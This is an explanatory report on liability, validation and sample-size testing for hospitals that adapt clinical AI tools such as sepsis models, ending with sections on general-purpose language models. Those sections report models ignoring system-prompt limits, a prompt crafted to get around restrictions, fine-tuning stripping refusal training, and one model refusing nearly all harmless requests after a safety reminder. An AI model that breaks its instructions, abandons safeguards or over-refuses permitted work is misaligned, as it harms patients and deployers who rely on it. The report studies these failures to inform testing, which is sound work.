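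Courts disagree about how much weight to give a manufacturer's instructions. In *Mulder v. Parke Davis* (1970), Minnesota's highest court treated a doctor's departure from a drug maker's clear instructions as enough to establish negligence unless the doctor could justify it. Utah's highest court held in *Ramon v. Farr* (1989) that a drug's package insert was only one piece of evidence about proper care. If courts treat AI tools similarly, a hospital that overrides a specification will need to explain why. Good results from a silent trial would be a strong explanation, while staff complaints about false alerts would be weaker if nobody had counted the extra missed cases.

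Following the instructions is also only evidence of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios for weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still found the owner at fault, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A hospital that knows its sepsis model misses two thirds of local cases could face a similar argument, even if hundreds of other hospitals use the model in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because courts have usually given more weight to custom in medicine than in other industries. But choosing software settings looks more like a management decision than a doctor's judgement about a patient.

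The hospital could warn staff not to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, add a simpler screening check or switch the tool off. It wouldn't necessarily have to retrain the model. Doing nothing after an internal report that the tool had failed would be hardest to defend.

This may give hospitals a reason not to look for failures, since a report can become evidence against them. Many states protect some internal quality reviews from disclosure, but the protection varies and may not cover routine software tests. Ignorance is a poor defence if a reasonable hospital would have checked. The incentive is still worrying, because a hospital that avoids testing may never find the weaknesses it needs to correct.

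Causation may be the hardest part of a sepsis claim to prove. Suppose a patient's risk of death is 20% with prompt treatment, and each hour of delay raises it by a relative 4%, which is one way to read the figure that Dutta and colleagues cite. After five hours, the risk is about 24%. If the patient dies, the chance that prompt treatment would have prevented the death is about 18%. Courts normally require more than 50%. Some states, such as Massachusetts, let families recover for a lost chance of survival, but others don't. A change to a model could therefore cause many deaths across a health system without any one family being able to prove its case, unless it has specific evidence that earlier treatment would have saved their relative.

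### Claims against the developer

A US patient can also bring a product liability claim against the developer for a dangerous design or inadequate warnings. Courts were long reluctant to treat software as a product, but that is changing, unevenly across states. Hospitals usually don't face this kind of liability because courts regard them as providing a service rather than selling the equipment they use. A hospital that sells its retrained model to others would have a weaker claim to that protection.

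The developer may reply that the hospital misused or altered the tool. Misuse is a strong defence if nobody could have foreseen it, but a developer can't easily call it unforeseeable if it knows customers often use an adult model on teenagers. Alteration can also be a defence, because a manufacturer is normally responsible for the product it supplied, not for somebody else's redesign.

Two New York cases about altered machines suggest how courts might assign responsibility. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine because the gate got in the way of production. A worker's hand was injured through the opening, and the court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for a design that the employer had altered. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder. The same court held that a manufacturer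 could still be liable for failing to warn of the danger of a foreseeable alteration.

By analogy, a developer would have a good defence if a hospital secretly replaced the weights of the developer's model. The defence would be much weaker if the developer supplied the retraining software and encouraged hospitals to use it without warning them of a known danger. It would also be weaker if the developer let users set the tool's threshold anywhere from 0 to 100 without warning them that high settings miss most cases.

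These analogies matter because there are few decisions about AI itself. Mello and Guha (2024) screened about 800 cases for *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* and found roughly 50 decisions on physical injuries involving software, most of it conventional. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), for example, a federal appeals court revived a family's claim that a badly designed ordering screen had led to a failure to monitor a patient after surgery. Lawsuits over insurers' algorithms concern a different question, whether a patient was entitled to coverage. No published US decision seems to have settled whether a hospital was negligent for changing, or not changing, a clinical prediction model's threshold or weights. Many injury cases settle privately, so the lack of decisions doesn't mean nobody has been harmed.

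### Contracts that shift the loss

A contract between a hospital and a developer usually can't stop a patient from suing either of them, but it can determine which one ultimately pays. Koppel and Kreda (2009) drew attention to "hold harmless" clauses in health software contracts, which could leave hospitals and clinicians responsible even when the vendor's software was faulty. Such clauses are often justified on the grounds that a trained clinician checks the output. That argument is less convincing when the software misses a case, because there is no alert to check.

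Suppose a jury awards a patient $2 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the hospital and 40% to the developer, whose share is $800,000. If the hospital has promised to indemnify the developer for claims involving modified software, it may have to reimburse that $800,000 and so bear the whole loss. Even without that promise, a cap on the developer's liability can have a similar effect. In some states, the patient can collect the full $2 million from the hospital, which then has to recover the developer's share. If the contract caps that recovery at $200,000, the hospital bears $1.8 million of the loss.

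A hospital that plans to adapt a tool should therefore read its contract's definition of "modification" before it changes anything. A broad definition could include setting a threshold that the developer told the hospital to choose. A fairer clause would make the hospital responsible for losses caused by its change and the developer responsible for existing faults. Even that clause could be hard to apply, because someone would have to run both versions on the patient's data to find out which one failed. The hospital would need to have kept both versions and the inputs, and the contract would need to allow the test. The hospital should also check whether its insurance covers software it has altered.

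### The duty not to discriminate

Federal civil rights law adds a duty that the contract can't transfer to the developer. Under 45 CFR 92.210, a rule adopted in 2024, health organisations that receive federal funding must not discriminate through "patient care decision support tools" on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The rule covers simple checklists as well as AI. Since May 2025, these organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination.

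The Deterioration Index is an obvious candidate because age is one of its inputs. Age can be medically relevant, so using it isn't automatically discriminatory, but the hospital has to consider how the score affects different groups. Changing the threshold can matter even when the model stays the same. Tuttle and colleagues found that, with one threshold for everyone, version 2 of Epic's sepsis model caught a much smaller share of cases in younger patients than in older ones. A hospital that raised the threshold would miss more cases in both groups and could leave younger patients with very little protection.

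In its explanation of the rule, the government said it may consider whether a hospital used a tool as its developer intended or customised it. It may also consider the hospital's resources, the information it received from the developer and whether it has a process for evaluating its tools. The rule doesn't forbid customisation, which a hospital might need to correct a disparity. But a hospital that retrains a model and checks only the overall AUROC will struggle to show that it made a reasonable effort. A hospital also can't assume that the supplied version is safe to use because the developer offered it. The federal health department is the main enforcer, and it is uncertain whether patients can sue over unintentional disparities.

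### One missed case under three sets of facts

Suppose a woman with pneumonia develops sepsis on a hospital ward at 2:00, but no alert sounds. Staff start antibiotics at 9:00, and she later dies. Medical experts agree that treatment at 2:00 would probably have saved her. The hospital uses an authorised tool for detecting sepsis. Its default alert threshold is 30, and the instructions allow any threshold from 25 to 40. For the European analysis, assume that the AI Act's high-risk rules and the new product liability rules both apply.

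In the first version of the case, the hospital used the tool as supplied and her score peaked at 27. The missing alert doesn't make the hospital negligent, although her family could still argue that nurses should have noticed her condition. Their case would be much stronger if the hospital had already found that the tool missed most septic patients at a threshold of 30. The specification allowed the hospital to lower the threshold to 25, and the alert would then have sounded. In Europe, the hospital could also have been required to report the problem and suspend the tool if it knew of a serious failure. In both places, the family would most naturally bring a product claim against the developer, but they would need to show a defect, such as a sensitivity well below the figure in the instructions.

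In the second version, the hospital had raised the threshold to 45 after complaints about false alerts, and her score peaked at 38. The default setting would have triggered an alert. If her score had peaked at 27, the change would have made no difference, and a claim based on it would fail. A US court would probably look at why the hospital chose 45, whether it had estimated how many more cases it would miss, and whether it gave staff another way to find them. The developer would blame the change, and the family might reply that the software should have blocked the setting or warned against it. In Europe, the hospital would have breached its duty to follow the instructions. Whether it would also have become the provider, and perhaps the manufacturer, depends on whether the threshold change counts as substantial, which is unsettled.

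In the third version, the hospital had retrained the model without the developer's approval. The supplied model would have given the patient a score of 38, but the retrained one gave her 22. The hospital may have had good evidence for the change. Suppose that in its tests, the supplied model caught 60 of 100 septic patients and the retrained one caught 70. The retrained model could have caught 18 patients whom the supplied one missed, while missing 8 whom the supplied one caught. This patient was like one of those 8, and her family can point out that the supplied model would have triggered an alert for her.

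Under US negligence law, the hospital could argue that retraining was reasonable at the time because tests showed that more patients would benefit. It would need records of those tests, including results for patients like her. The developer would have a strong alteration defence, and the contract might make the hospital pay the developer's legal costs too.

The same tests would protect the hospital less in Europe. It would probably have become the provider under the AI Act and taken on the manufacturer's obligations under device law, unless it met the conditions for an in-house device. If a court also treated it as the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, the family wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to show that the retrained model was defective. The 8 patients it lost might be their best evidence.

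## Can hospitals tell whether an adaptation works?

A hospital that changes a prediction model needs test results to protect its patients and, if one of them sues, to defend the change. A large health system can collect enough cases for a basic test in weeks, but a small hospital may need years.

### How many hospitals test their models

In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed US hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 annual survey about their software. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, according to Healthcare Dive. Of these hospitals, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on local data and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works. Testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had high profit margins or belonged to a health system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not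 enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

The newest federal figures on testing are much higher, but they include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested it for accuracy in 2024 and 74% had tested it for bias.

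| Hospitals that tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| At least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| At least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |

Nong's figures are close to the "all or most" rows for 2023, so they should be compared with 71% and 57%. The share of hospitals that do any testing hardly changed, but more hospitals now test most of what they run.

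Independent hospitals did not share in the improvement. In 2024, 76% of hospitals that belonged to health systems tested all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 66% the year before. Among independent hospitals, the share fell slightly, from 44% to 41%. In 2024, 62% of system hospitals and 31% of independent hospitals tested all or most of their models for bias. Epic's customers were also more likely to test their models than hospitals with other record software (80% compared with 52% for accuracy).

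These figures probably make hospitals look better than they are. Only 51% of hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and nobody checked the answers. A hospital could also count a test on data from anywhere in its health system, even if the data included few of its own patients. Another 15% did not know whether they had tested for accuracy. AHA's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) presents it as good news that most hospitals test but notes that the depth of testing varies.

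The surveys provide even less information about adaptations. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that about half of the hospitals using AI in 2025 had "self-developed" tools, and they think most of these are modified commercial products. The AHA did not ask whether hospitals retest a model after changing it.

In November 2024 Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, told an agency panel that he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. If validating means measuring accuracy, his claim was too strong. Mass General Brigham tested its localised sepsis model before showing staff any scores, and MetroHealth went further and ran a randomised trial.

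But those are large organisations with research staff, and even such research tends to come late. Wong and colleagues published the first multicentre test of version 2 of Epic's sepsis model more than three years after its release, by which time hundreds of hospitals were using it. They also say that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them internally. If validating means showing that patients do better, MetroHealth is a rare exception. Califf's remark was unfair to the best-equipped systems, but it reasonably describes many independent hospitals.

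### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a hospital expects its model to have a sensitivity of about 60% and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points. If p is the sensitivity and n is the number of septic patients in the test, the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Solving for n gives:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

With p = 0.60 and a margin of 0.05, n is 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025, or about 369 patients with sepsis. At the 3.3% incidence that Wong and colleagues found across four health systems, the hospital would need about 11,200 encounters to find them. Before exclusions, incidence at those systems ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%, so the hospital could need from 5,200 to 16,800 encounters.

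The time this takes varies widely. The last row of the table is based on the two critical access hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues.

| | Sepsis cases | Study period | Time to reach 369 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emory (six hospitals) | 1,880 | 2 months | 12 days |
| University of Michigan | 1,345 | 4 months | 5 weeks |
| MetroHealth | 1,850 | 13 months | 11 weeks |
| Two critical access hospitals | 102 | 5.5 months | 20 months |

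The two small hospitals had 11,215 encounters, almost exactly the number in the calculation above, but only 0.9% involved sepsis. With 102 cases, they could measure a sensitivity of 60% only to within about 10 points. They could measure specificity to within 1 point, because they had more than 11,000 patients without sepsis. A small hospital can therefore soon show that a model raises too many false alerts, but it needs far longer to show that the model misses too many patients. It could easily raise the alert threshold before it knows how many patients the model misses.

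About 93 cases are enough for a wider margin of 10 points, which would still let the hospital rule out a disastrous model, even if it couldn't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

Even large hospital systems can have too few cases to evaluate subgroups, because each subgroup needs its own 369. Dutta and colleagues had 5,832 septic patients across nine hospitals, but only 209 were Asian, which gives a margin of error of almost 7 points. Another 36 were multiracial or from smaller groups, which gives a margin of about 16 points. If a group makes up 10% of a hospital's septic patients, the hospital needs about 3,690 cases in all to evaluate that group. At 3.3% incidence, that takes about 112,000 encounters.

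To find out whether an adaptation helped, the hospital has to compare the old model with the new one, and it can need far fewer patients if it tests both on the same group. Suppose retraining raises sensitivity from 60% to 65%. If the hospital tests each model on a different group, it needs about 2,900 septic patients in total for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If it tests both models on the same patients, it may need only about 400, assuming that the new model alone catches 9% of all septic patients and the old model alone catches 4%. For the same improvement in sensitivity, the hospital needs more patients if the models disagree more often.

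By this standard, the test of the retrained model in the third missed-sepsis example was too small. Among its 100 septic patients, the retrained model alone caught 18 and the old model alone caught 8. A gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time even if the two models were equally good.

### A local test, step by step

The team should first write down what counts as sepsis, when it begins and what result would justify the change. Otherwise it can pick whichever definition makes the new model look best. Under the three definitions that Dutta and colleagues used, the median time from arrival to the onset of sepsis ranged from 1.7 to 5.8 hours, so the same alert could be early under one definition and late under another. Dutta and colleagues also checked their automated definitions against 35 randomly chosen patient records. This takes little effort, and without it a faulty database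 query could spoil every later result.

The hospital next runs a silent trial of the old and new models on the same live patients, none of whom were in the training data, and keeps both models and their thresholds fixed. Live data matter because stored records can include readings that nurses entered hours late, which the model would not have had in time to use. If staff can still see the old model's alerts, those alerts may affect who gets treated and who counts as septic. The hospital can't fully remove this problem without switching off the old model, so it should at least record which patients staff were alerted about.

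In its analysis, the hospital should count only scores produced before clinicians began to test for or treat sepsis. It should also measure how much warning staff would have had. In Oregon, version 2 flagged septic patients a median of 10.3 hours before they met the criteria for sepsis, but only 3.4 hours before a clinician's first relevant order. At least a quarter of the flagged septic patients had no warning before that order.

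The team then looks at groups that an average can hide, including patients in different wards and those the model can't score. At Mass General Brigham, the localised model's AUROC was 0.95 among patients whom triage staff rated less urgent and 0.74 among those who needed immediate care. Some of that drop is expected because very sick patients are more alike in risk, but the model is still least helpful in distinguishing between them. For groups with few cases, staff can read the records of every missed patient. A dozen records won't give a reliable percentage, but they may reveal a common cause, such as oxygen readings that never reach the model.

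If the new model passes, the hospital can pilot it in one ward or department. Randomising which patients' alerts staff can see, as MetroHealth did, costs little and gives the hospital a fair comparison group. A pilot of MetroHealth's size can detect faster treatment but usually not fewer deaths. A trial would need about 750 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in deaths that MetroHealth observed (6.0% compared with 9.9%). MetroHealth had about 300, and the true effect may well be smaller. The hospital should also measure the extra work for staff and check whether patients without alerts wait longer.

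After the pilot, the hospital monitors the model in routine use. Weekly counts of alerts and missing inputs can reveal a fault long before there are enough sepsis cases to measure accuracy. Accuracy is also harder to interpret by then, because the alerts prompt treatment that changes patients' outcomes.

Finally, the hospital should agree on a rule for stopping before the pilot begins. For example, it could review 20 septic patients every quarter and pause the model if it caught eight or fewer. If sensitivity were still 60%, the hospital would pause a sound model in about 6% of quarters, or roughly one year in five. If sensitivity had fallen to 40%, it would pause the model in about 60% of quarters. A hospital that finds those odds unacceptable has to review more cases. Because false alarms are common, the hospital should respond to a pause by investigating and returning to the previous version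 or another way of screening, rather than withdrawing the model permanently.

Somebody also needs the authority to carry out the rule. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals hold more than one person or group accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter hold four accountable. Several reviewers may notice more problems, but if none of them can switch off a dangerous model alone, it could keep running while they discuss it.

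### Repeating the test

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues want hospitals to repeat local validation regularly, because patients, software and habits change after the first test. The case is even stronger for a model that a hospital has adapted. If a standard model begins to fail, another hospital with the same version may notice first and warn the developer. A hospital that has retrained its model can't rely on others to find its faults, because no other hospital runs that version.

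The cost of testing depends on how much of the work a hospital can automate. If a clinician spent half an hour confirming each of 369 sepsis cases, one test would take about 185 hours, not counting the time to search for cases among the other patients. A definition of sepsis that a computer can apply to the records avoids most of this work, but an analyst has to write and maintain it. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals with predictive AI use it for about five purposes on average, and each may need its own outcome definition and tests. An independent hospital has to pay an analyst's whole salary, which a health system can spread over many hospitals.

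Frequent testing can also do harm if a hospital reacts to every result, because a sensitivity of 60% measured on 20 cases has a margin of error of about 21 points. The hospital would do better to combine results from several quarters before changing the model, and to run an extra test whenever it has a specific reason to expect trouble, such as a software update, a new laboratory system or a new standard bundle of orders.

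### What developers disclose

A hospital can plan a better test if it knows how the developer built the model. A rule from ONC (2024), the federal health IT office, required developers of certified health record software to disclose such information about their predictive tools. According to Nonalgorithmic, they had to supply 31 items from January 2025, including who funded the tool and how the developer would maintain it. The developer's definition of sepsis and the makeup of the training data are especially useful for testing because they suggest which local patients the model is most likely to miss.

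This duty ends when ONC's new rule takes effect on December 28, 2026. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking*, 2026). The final rule removed only 14 (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026), but it still dropped the AI disclosures.

ONC proposed ending the disclosure duty partly because nobody had shown the disclosures to be clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. That is a weak reason, because the duty had been in force for less than a year when ONC made the proposal. In its 2025 survey form, the AHA (2025) asked hospitals how many of their tools they had such information for and whether the people using the tools could see it. The answers could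 help settle whether the disclosures are useful, but Richwine and colleagues' analysis of that survey covers adoption rather than disclosure.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues that developers will have more time to support their customers' specific needs. Some may, and a hospital with enough buying power can require disclosure and help with testing in its contract, though a small hospital has less leverage. Until the duty to disclose ends, any hospital can save a copy of what its developers disclose.

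Developers can also withhold details as trade secrets. Dutta and colleagues say that Epic gives its customers full details of how it developed version 2, but outsiders get much less. Wong and colleagues cite a video call with two Epic employees as their source for Epic's own accuracy figures, an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Those figures were a fair guide, since the four outside systems got 0.82 to 0.92, but a hospital choosing between products can't look up figures shared only in a video call.

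Secrecy hinders repairing a model more than testing it. A silent trial needs only the model's scores and the patients' outcomes, so a hospital can measure how often a secret model fails. But without the weights or a list of the inputs, it may be unable to find out why. It might then retrain the model when the fault was that the software had matched one laboratory result to the wrong input.

### Certification and shared testing

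In September 2025 the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. Hospitals that follow it assign responsibility for their AI tools, assess them for risk and bias, monitor them in use and report safety problems confidentially.

The Joint Commission followed it with a certification programme in June 2026. According to HIT Consultant, the programme covers governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and validation of safety performance, and transparency. Certification could give hospital managers a reason to pay for testing. But it applies to an organisation, so it can show that a hospital has a sensible process without showing that any particular adaptation works. A critical access hospital with an excellent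 committee would still have only about 110 sepsis cases a year to test an adaptation on.

Shared testing could help with that shortage. In *JAMA* in late 2023, Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" to evaluate health AI. A laboratory with records from many hospitals could test how well a system works for patient subgroups too rare for any single hospital to study. It couldn't test how a particular hospital's staff respond to alerts, and its results wouldn't cover a version that a hospital later retrained.

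Small hospitals could also pool their results directly. Wong and colleagues ran the same analysis separately at four health systems and combined the results without sharing patient data. If four critical access hospitals did this, they would collect 369 sepsis cases in less than a year. They would need an analyst, whom they could share, and perhaps outside funding. Richwine and colleagues suggest that the federal Rural Health Transformation Program could help such hospitals build the capacity to use AI.

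Pooling works only if the hospitals run the same model at the same threshold, and each hospital still has to check its own results for signs that it differs from the rest. The four hospitals could adapt the model together and test the new version on all their patients. If each retrained its own copy instead, each would have only about 110 cases a year for testing.

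## What changes with general-purpose language models?

A sepsis model turns a fixed set of inputs into a score, which a hospital can check against what happened to the patient. A general-purpose language model, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, accepts any text and writes a reply. The same model can draft a discharge letter, explain a drug interaction and suggest a diagnosis without any change to the software.

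The intended use of a general-purpose language model is hard to keep fixed. A hospital has to build a new routine around Epic's deterioration score to give it a new role, but one employee can create a new medical use for a language model by typing a sentence. Hospitals and software companies usually add a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets the model's role and limits. The prompt works like a specification, except that the deployer often writes it and the model may not follow it.

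General abilities also make the rules for medical devices harder to apply. EU law requires manufacturers to identify, estimate, reduce and monitor a device's risks. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that large language models don't fit that approach, even after fine-tuning (further training) for one medical task. A manufacturer can list the ways a sepsis score might go wrong, but can't do this for a model that will also answer questions nobody planned for.

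### Telling a model to stay within the rules

In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), later published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether a prompt can restrict a model to a permitted use. They told GPT-4 and Llama 3 to support a health professional's judgement without directing it. They also warned the models against giving specific diagnoses or treatments, especially in emergencies, because under the FDA's tests for decision support such output would make the software a medical device.

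They then asked for advice in five specialties, first on preventive care and then on an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), stroke or opioid overdose. They put each request to each model five times, for a total of 25 emergency replies per model. Both models went outside their instructions in response to these ordinary questions. GPT-4 gave device-like advice in all 25 emergency replies and Llama 3 in 13. A further request, designed to get around the prompt, succeeded less often, in 80% of GPT-4's replies and 36% of Llama 3's.

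Both models' final replies on preventive care complied. But in four cases, Llama 3 started to give device-like advice and then replaced it with an apology, as if a separate filter had caught the text.

Breaking the prompt could be safer for the patient than following it. For an opioid overdose, GPT-4 recommended calling emergency services and giving naloxone, the standard antidote. A model that withheld this advice to avoid acting as a medical device would be more dangerous. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but this seems to conflict with their own list of selected replies, in which Llama 3 recommends aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin doesn't treat anaphylaxis or an opioid overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

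The models date from May 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The legal problem remains, because software for urgent decisions still counts as a device under the FDA's 2026 guidance. Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators may need a new kind of authorisation for "generalized" decision support, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how best to test a product with such a broad use.

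### What the developers' terms allow

For most language models, the nearest thing to a statement of intended use is the developer's terms. The three main American developers differ considerably.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that its services are not meant for diagnosing or treating patients and make the customer responsible for complying with the law in any medical use. But OpenAI also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare. The same terms tell users of that product to verify its output and not to rely mainly on it when making decisions about a patient, and they forbid using it to analyse medical images, heart tracings or genomic sequences. These conditions closely follow the US criteria for exempting decision-support software from medical device law, so OpenAI probably wrote them to keep the product exempt.

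OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, also prohibit customers from building or offering tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Customers may not automate high-stakes medical actions without human review.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows a wider range of uses but specifies safeguards in more detail. Customers may use Claude to diagnose a condition, recommend a treatment or set triage priority if a qualified person reviews the recommendation and has the authority to change it. The patient must also be told that AI was involved. Neither condition applies to internal drafting, research or summaries that are not the final recommendation. This exception could cover much of a hospital's work, including some that carries risk. For example, a summary that omits a patient's fever can mislead a doctor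 as badly as a wrong diagnosis can.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) apply to developers who build software with the Gemini API. They forbid use in clinical practice, medical advice, and any use that a medical device regulator oversees. However, they don't cover direct use of Google Cloud, which has its own terms. Google Cloud (2024) promoted Gemini for building healthcare products and described tools that help clinicians answer complex medical questions. A hospital therefore has to check which Google contract it has signed to tell whether a clinical use overrides Google's intended use.

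| | Forbids | Permits | Leaves to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tailored medical advice to others without a licensed professional; high-stakes medical actions without human review | Support for professionals who check the output | Compliance with the law in any medical use |
| Anthropic | Diagnosis, treatment or triage advice without qualified review and disclosure | The same advice with both safeguards; internal drafts and summaries without them | Finding a qualified reviewer, who remains responsible for the result |
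| Google (Gemini API) | Clinical practice, medical advice and uses overseen by a device regulator | Other professional and business uses | Choosing suitable safety settings |

Suppose a hospital wants a model to read emergency department notes and flag possible sepsis to a doctor. Google's API terms forbid this. Anthropic's policy allows it if the doctor reviews each flag and the patient knows AI is being used. OpenAI's usage policies seem to allow it with a doctor involved, but its service terms exclude diagnosis from the intended use. The risk to the patient could be the same in all three cases, so the terms are an even weaker guide to safety than the specification of a model built to detect sepsis.

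Developers' usage policies also change often. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited the safeguards for high-risk uses to consumer-facing products, but the current policy also applies them to hospitals and other businesses. A hospital that complied last year could now be in breach without changing how it uses the model.

The consumer products carry similar disclaimers. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* reports that ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare both disclaim liability for the accuracy of health-related answers and state that they are not for diagnosis or treatment. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such disclaimers as one way developers try to shift liability to users. A disclaimer may help a developer against a claim by its own customer, but it may not bind a patient who never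 accepted the terms.

### Use outside the terms

A developer's terms restrict what customers may do, but they usually don't stop the model from answering. When OpenAI introduced an earlier version of its rule on licensed advice in October 2025, Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* pointed out that people could still ask OpenAI's models for medical advice.

Language models are already common in hospitals. Richwine and colleagues found that more US hospitals had adopted generative AI, which includes these models, than predictive AI. But adoption figures don't measure how many hospitals or clinicians go beyond the developers' terms. A hospital can count the alerts from its sepsis model, but it may have no record of a doctor typing a patient's symptoms into a personal chatbot account.

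The evidence for such use is therefore mostly indirect. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that the public increasingly relies on general models for health decisions, despite the models' own statements advising against it. Researchers are also testing uses that some terms exclude. *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy* tested general models on children's heart tracings, which users may not ask ChatGPT for Healthcare to analyse. The researchers concluded that the evidence doesn't support routine use outside validated, supervised settings. Such studies are a reasonable way to find out whether a forbidden use would be safe, as long as the models' answers don't influence care in the meantime.

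### What fine-tuning can do to safety training

Before release, developers train a language model to refuse dangerous requests and to handle sensitive ones with care. This behaviour depends on the same weights as the model's other abilities. If a hospital fine-tunes the model on 10,000 discharge letters, the training adjusts those weights to produce better letters. The letters contain no dangerous requests, so the training won't correct the model if it gets worse at refusing them.

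In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on even harmless, widely used data can weaken its safety training, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data does.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) later found the same effect with medical data. After a version of Llama 3.1 was fine-tuned on medical exam questions, its refusal rate on three sets of harmful requests fell to between 62% and 67%. The paper proposes a fine-tuning method that protects the parts of the model's internal representations linked to refusal, and reports that this preserves more safety while keeping the model useful.

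In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 1,100 high-risk medical questions. The general-purpose 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. A medical version called UltraMedical gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, and another medical version to 4.8%. Medical fine-tuning doesn't always make a model much less safe, but a hospital can't assume that a fine-tuned model is still safe. The study compared finished models from different teams, so it can't show which part of UltraMedical's training caused the difference.

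In a second study, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. They compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. Seven of the medical models broke ethical rules less often than their counterparts, and the average difference was small and not statistically significant. The UltraMedical models did badly in the other study but were safer than their general versions in this one.

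The results may conflict because the models started at different levels of safety. In the study by Li and colleagues, the general Llama model refused almost everything it should have, so fine-tuning could only make it less safe. In the robot test, every Llama model broke the rules more than 60% of the time, so there was much less safety to lose. A model can therefore seem to gain or lose safety depending on which test the hospital chooses.

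A general safety test can also miss a loss of safety in the area where people use the model. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a credit-risk model that its developers fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. On general tests, its refusal rate fell by only 4 percentage points. When testers tried to get it to break fair-lending standards, it refused none of their requests, and 96% of its replies used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision. A hospital could make the same mistake if it fine-tuned a model to prioritise referrals and then tested only whether the model still refused to help with crimes.

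A retrained sepsis model is easier to check than a fine-tuned language model. If the new version misses more septic patients, its sensitivity falls, and the hospital would measure sensitivity anyway. Errors in the sepsis labels can hide some failures, but the hospital knows which task to examine. A language model fine-tuned to write discharge letters can score better on every letter while becoming less safe on questions about drug doses, and testing the letters would not reveal this.

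Fewer refusals can sometimes help, however. A doctor treating an overdose may need exact information about toxic doses, which a cautious general model might withhold. The same information could be dangerous if a patient in crisis can use the tool. A hospital therefore has to test the tool for both harmful answers and unhelpful refusals, with the people who will have access to it.

Even a change to the prompt needs both tests. Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 models that broke the rules most often. Their average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. One small medical model, MedGemma 4B, went from refusing 7% of harmless instructions to 96%, which would make it useless on a ward.

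### When a modifier becomes the provider in Europe

The EU's AI Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained the models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model generally becomes a provider too if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

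Few hospitals will come near that limit. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Full fine-tuning needs roughly as much computing per token as the original training, so a hospital would have to fine-tune the model on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the limit. Ten million clinical notes of 1,000 tokens each would total 10 billion tokens, or 0.2% of that amount.

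The Commission's rule is easy to apply, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. The credit-risk model stopped refusing requests on fair-lending grounds after training on about a thousand examples, a change that would count as trivial under the rule.

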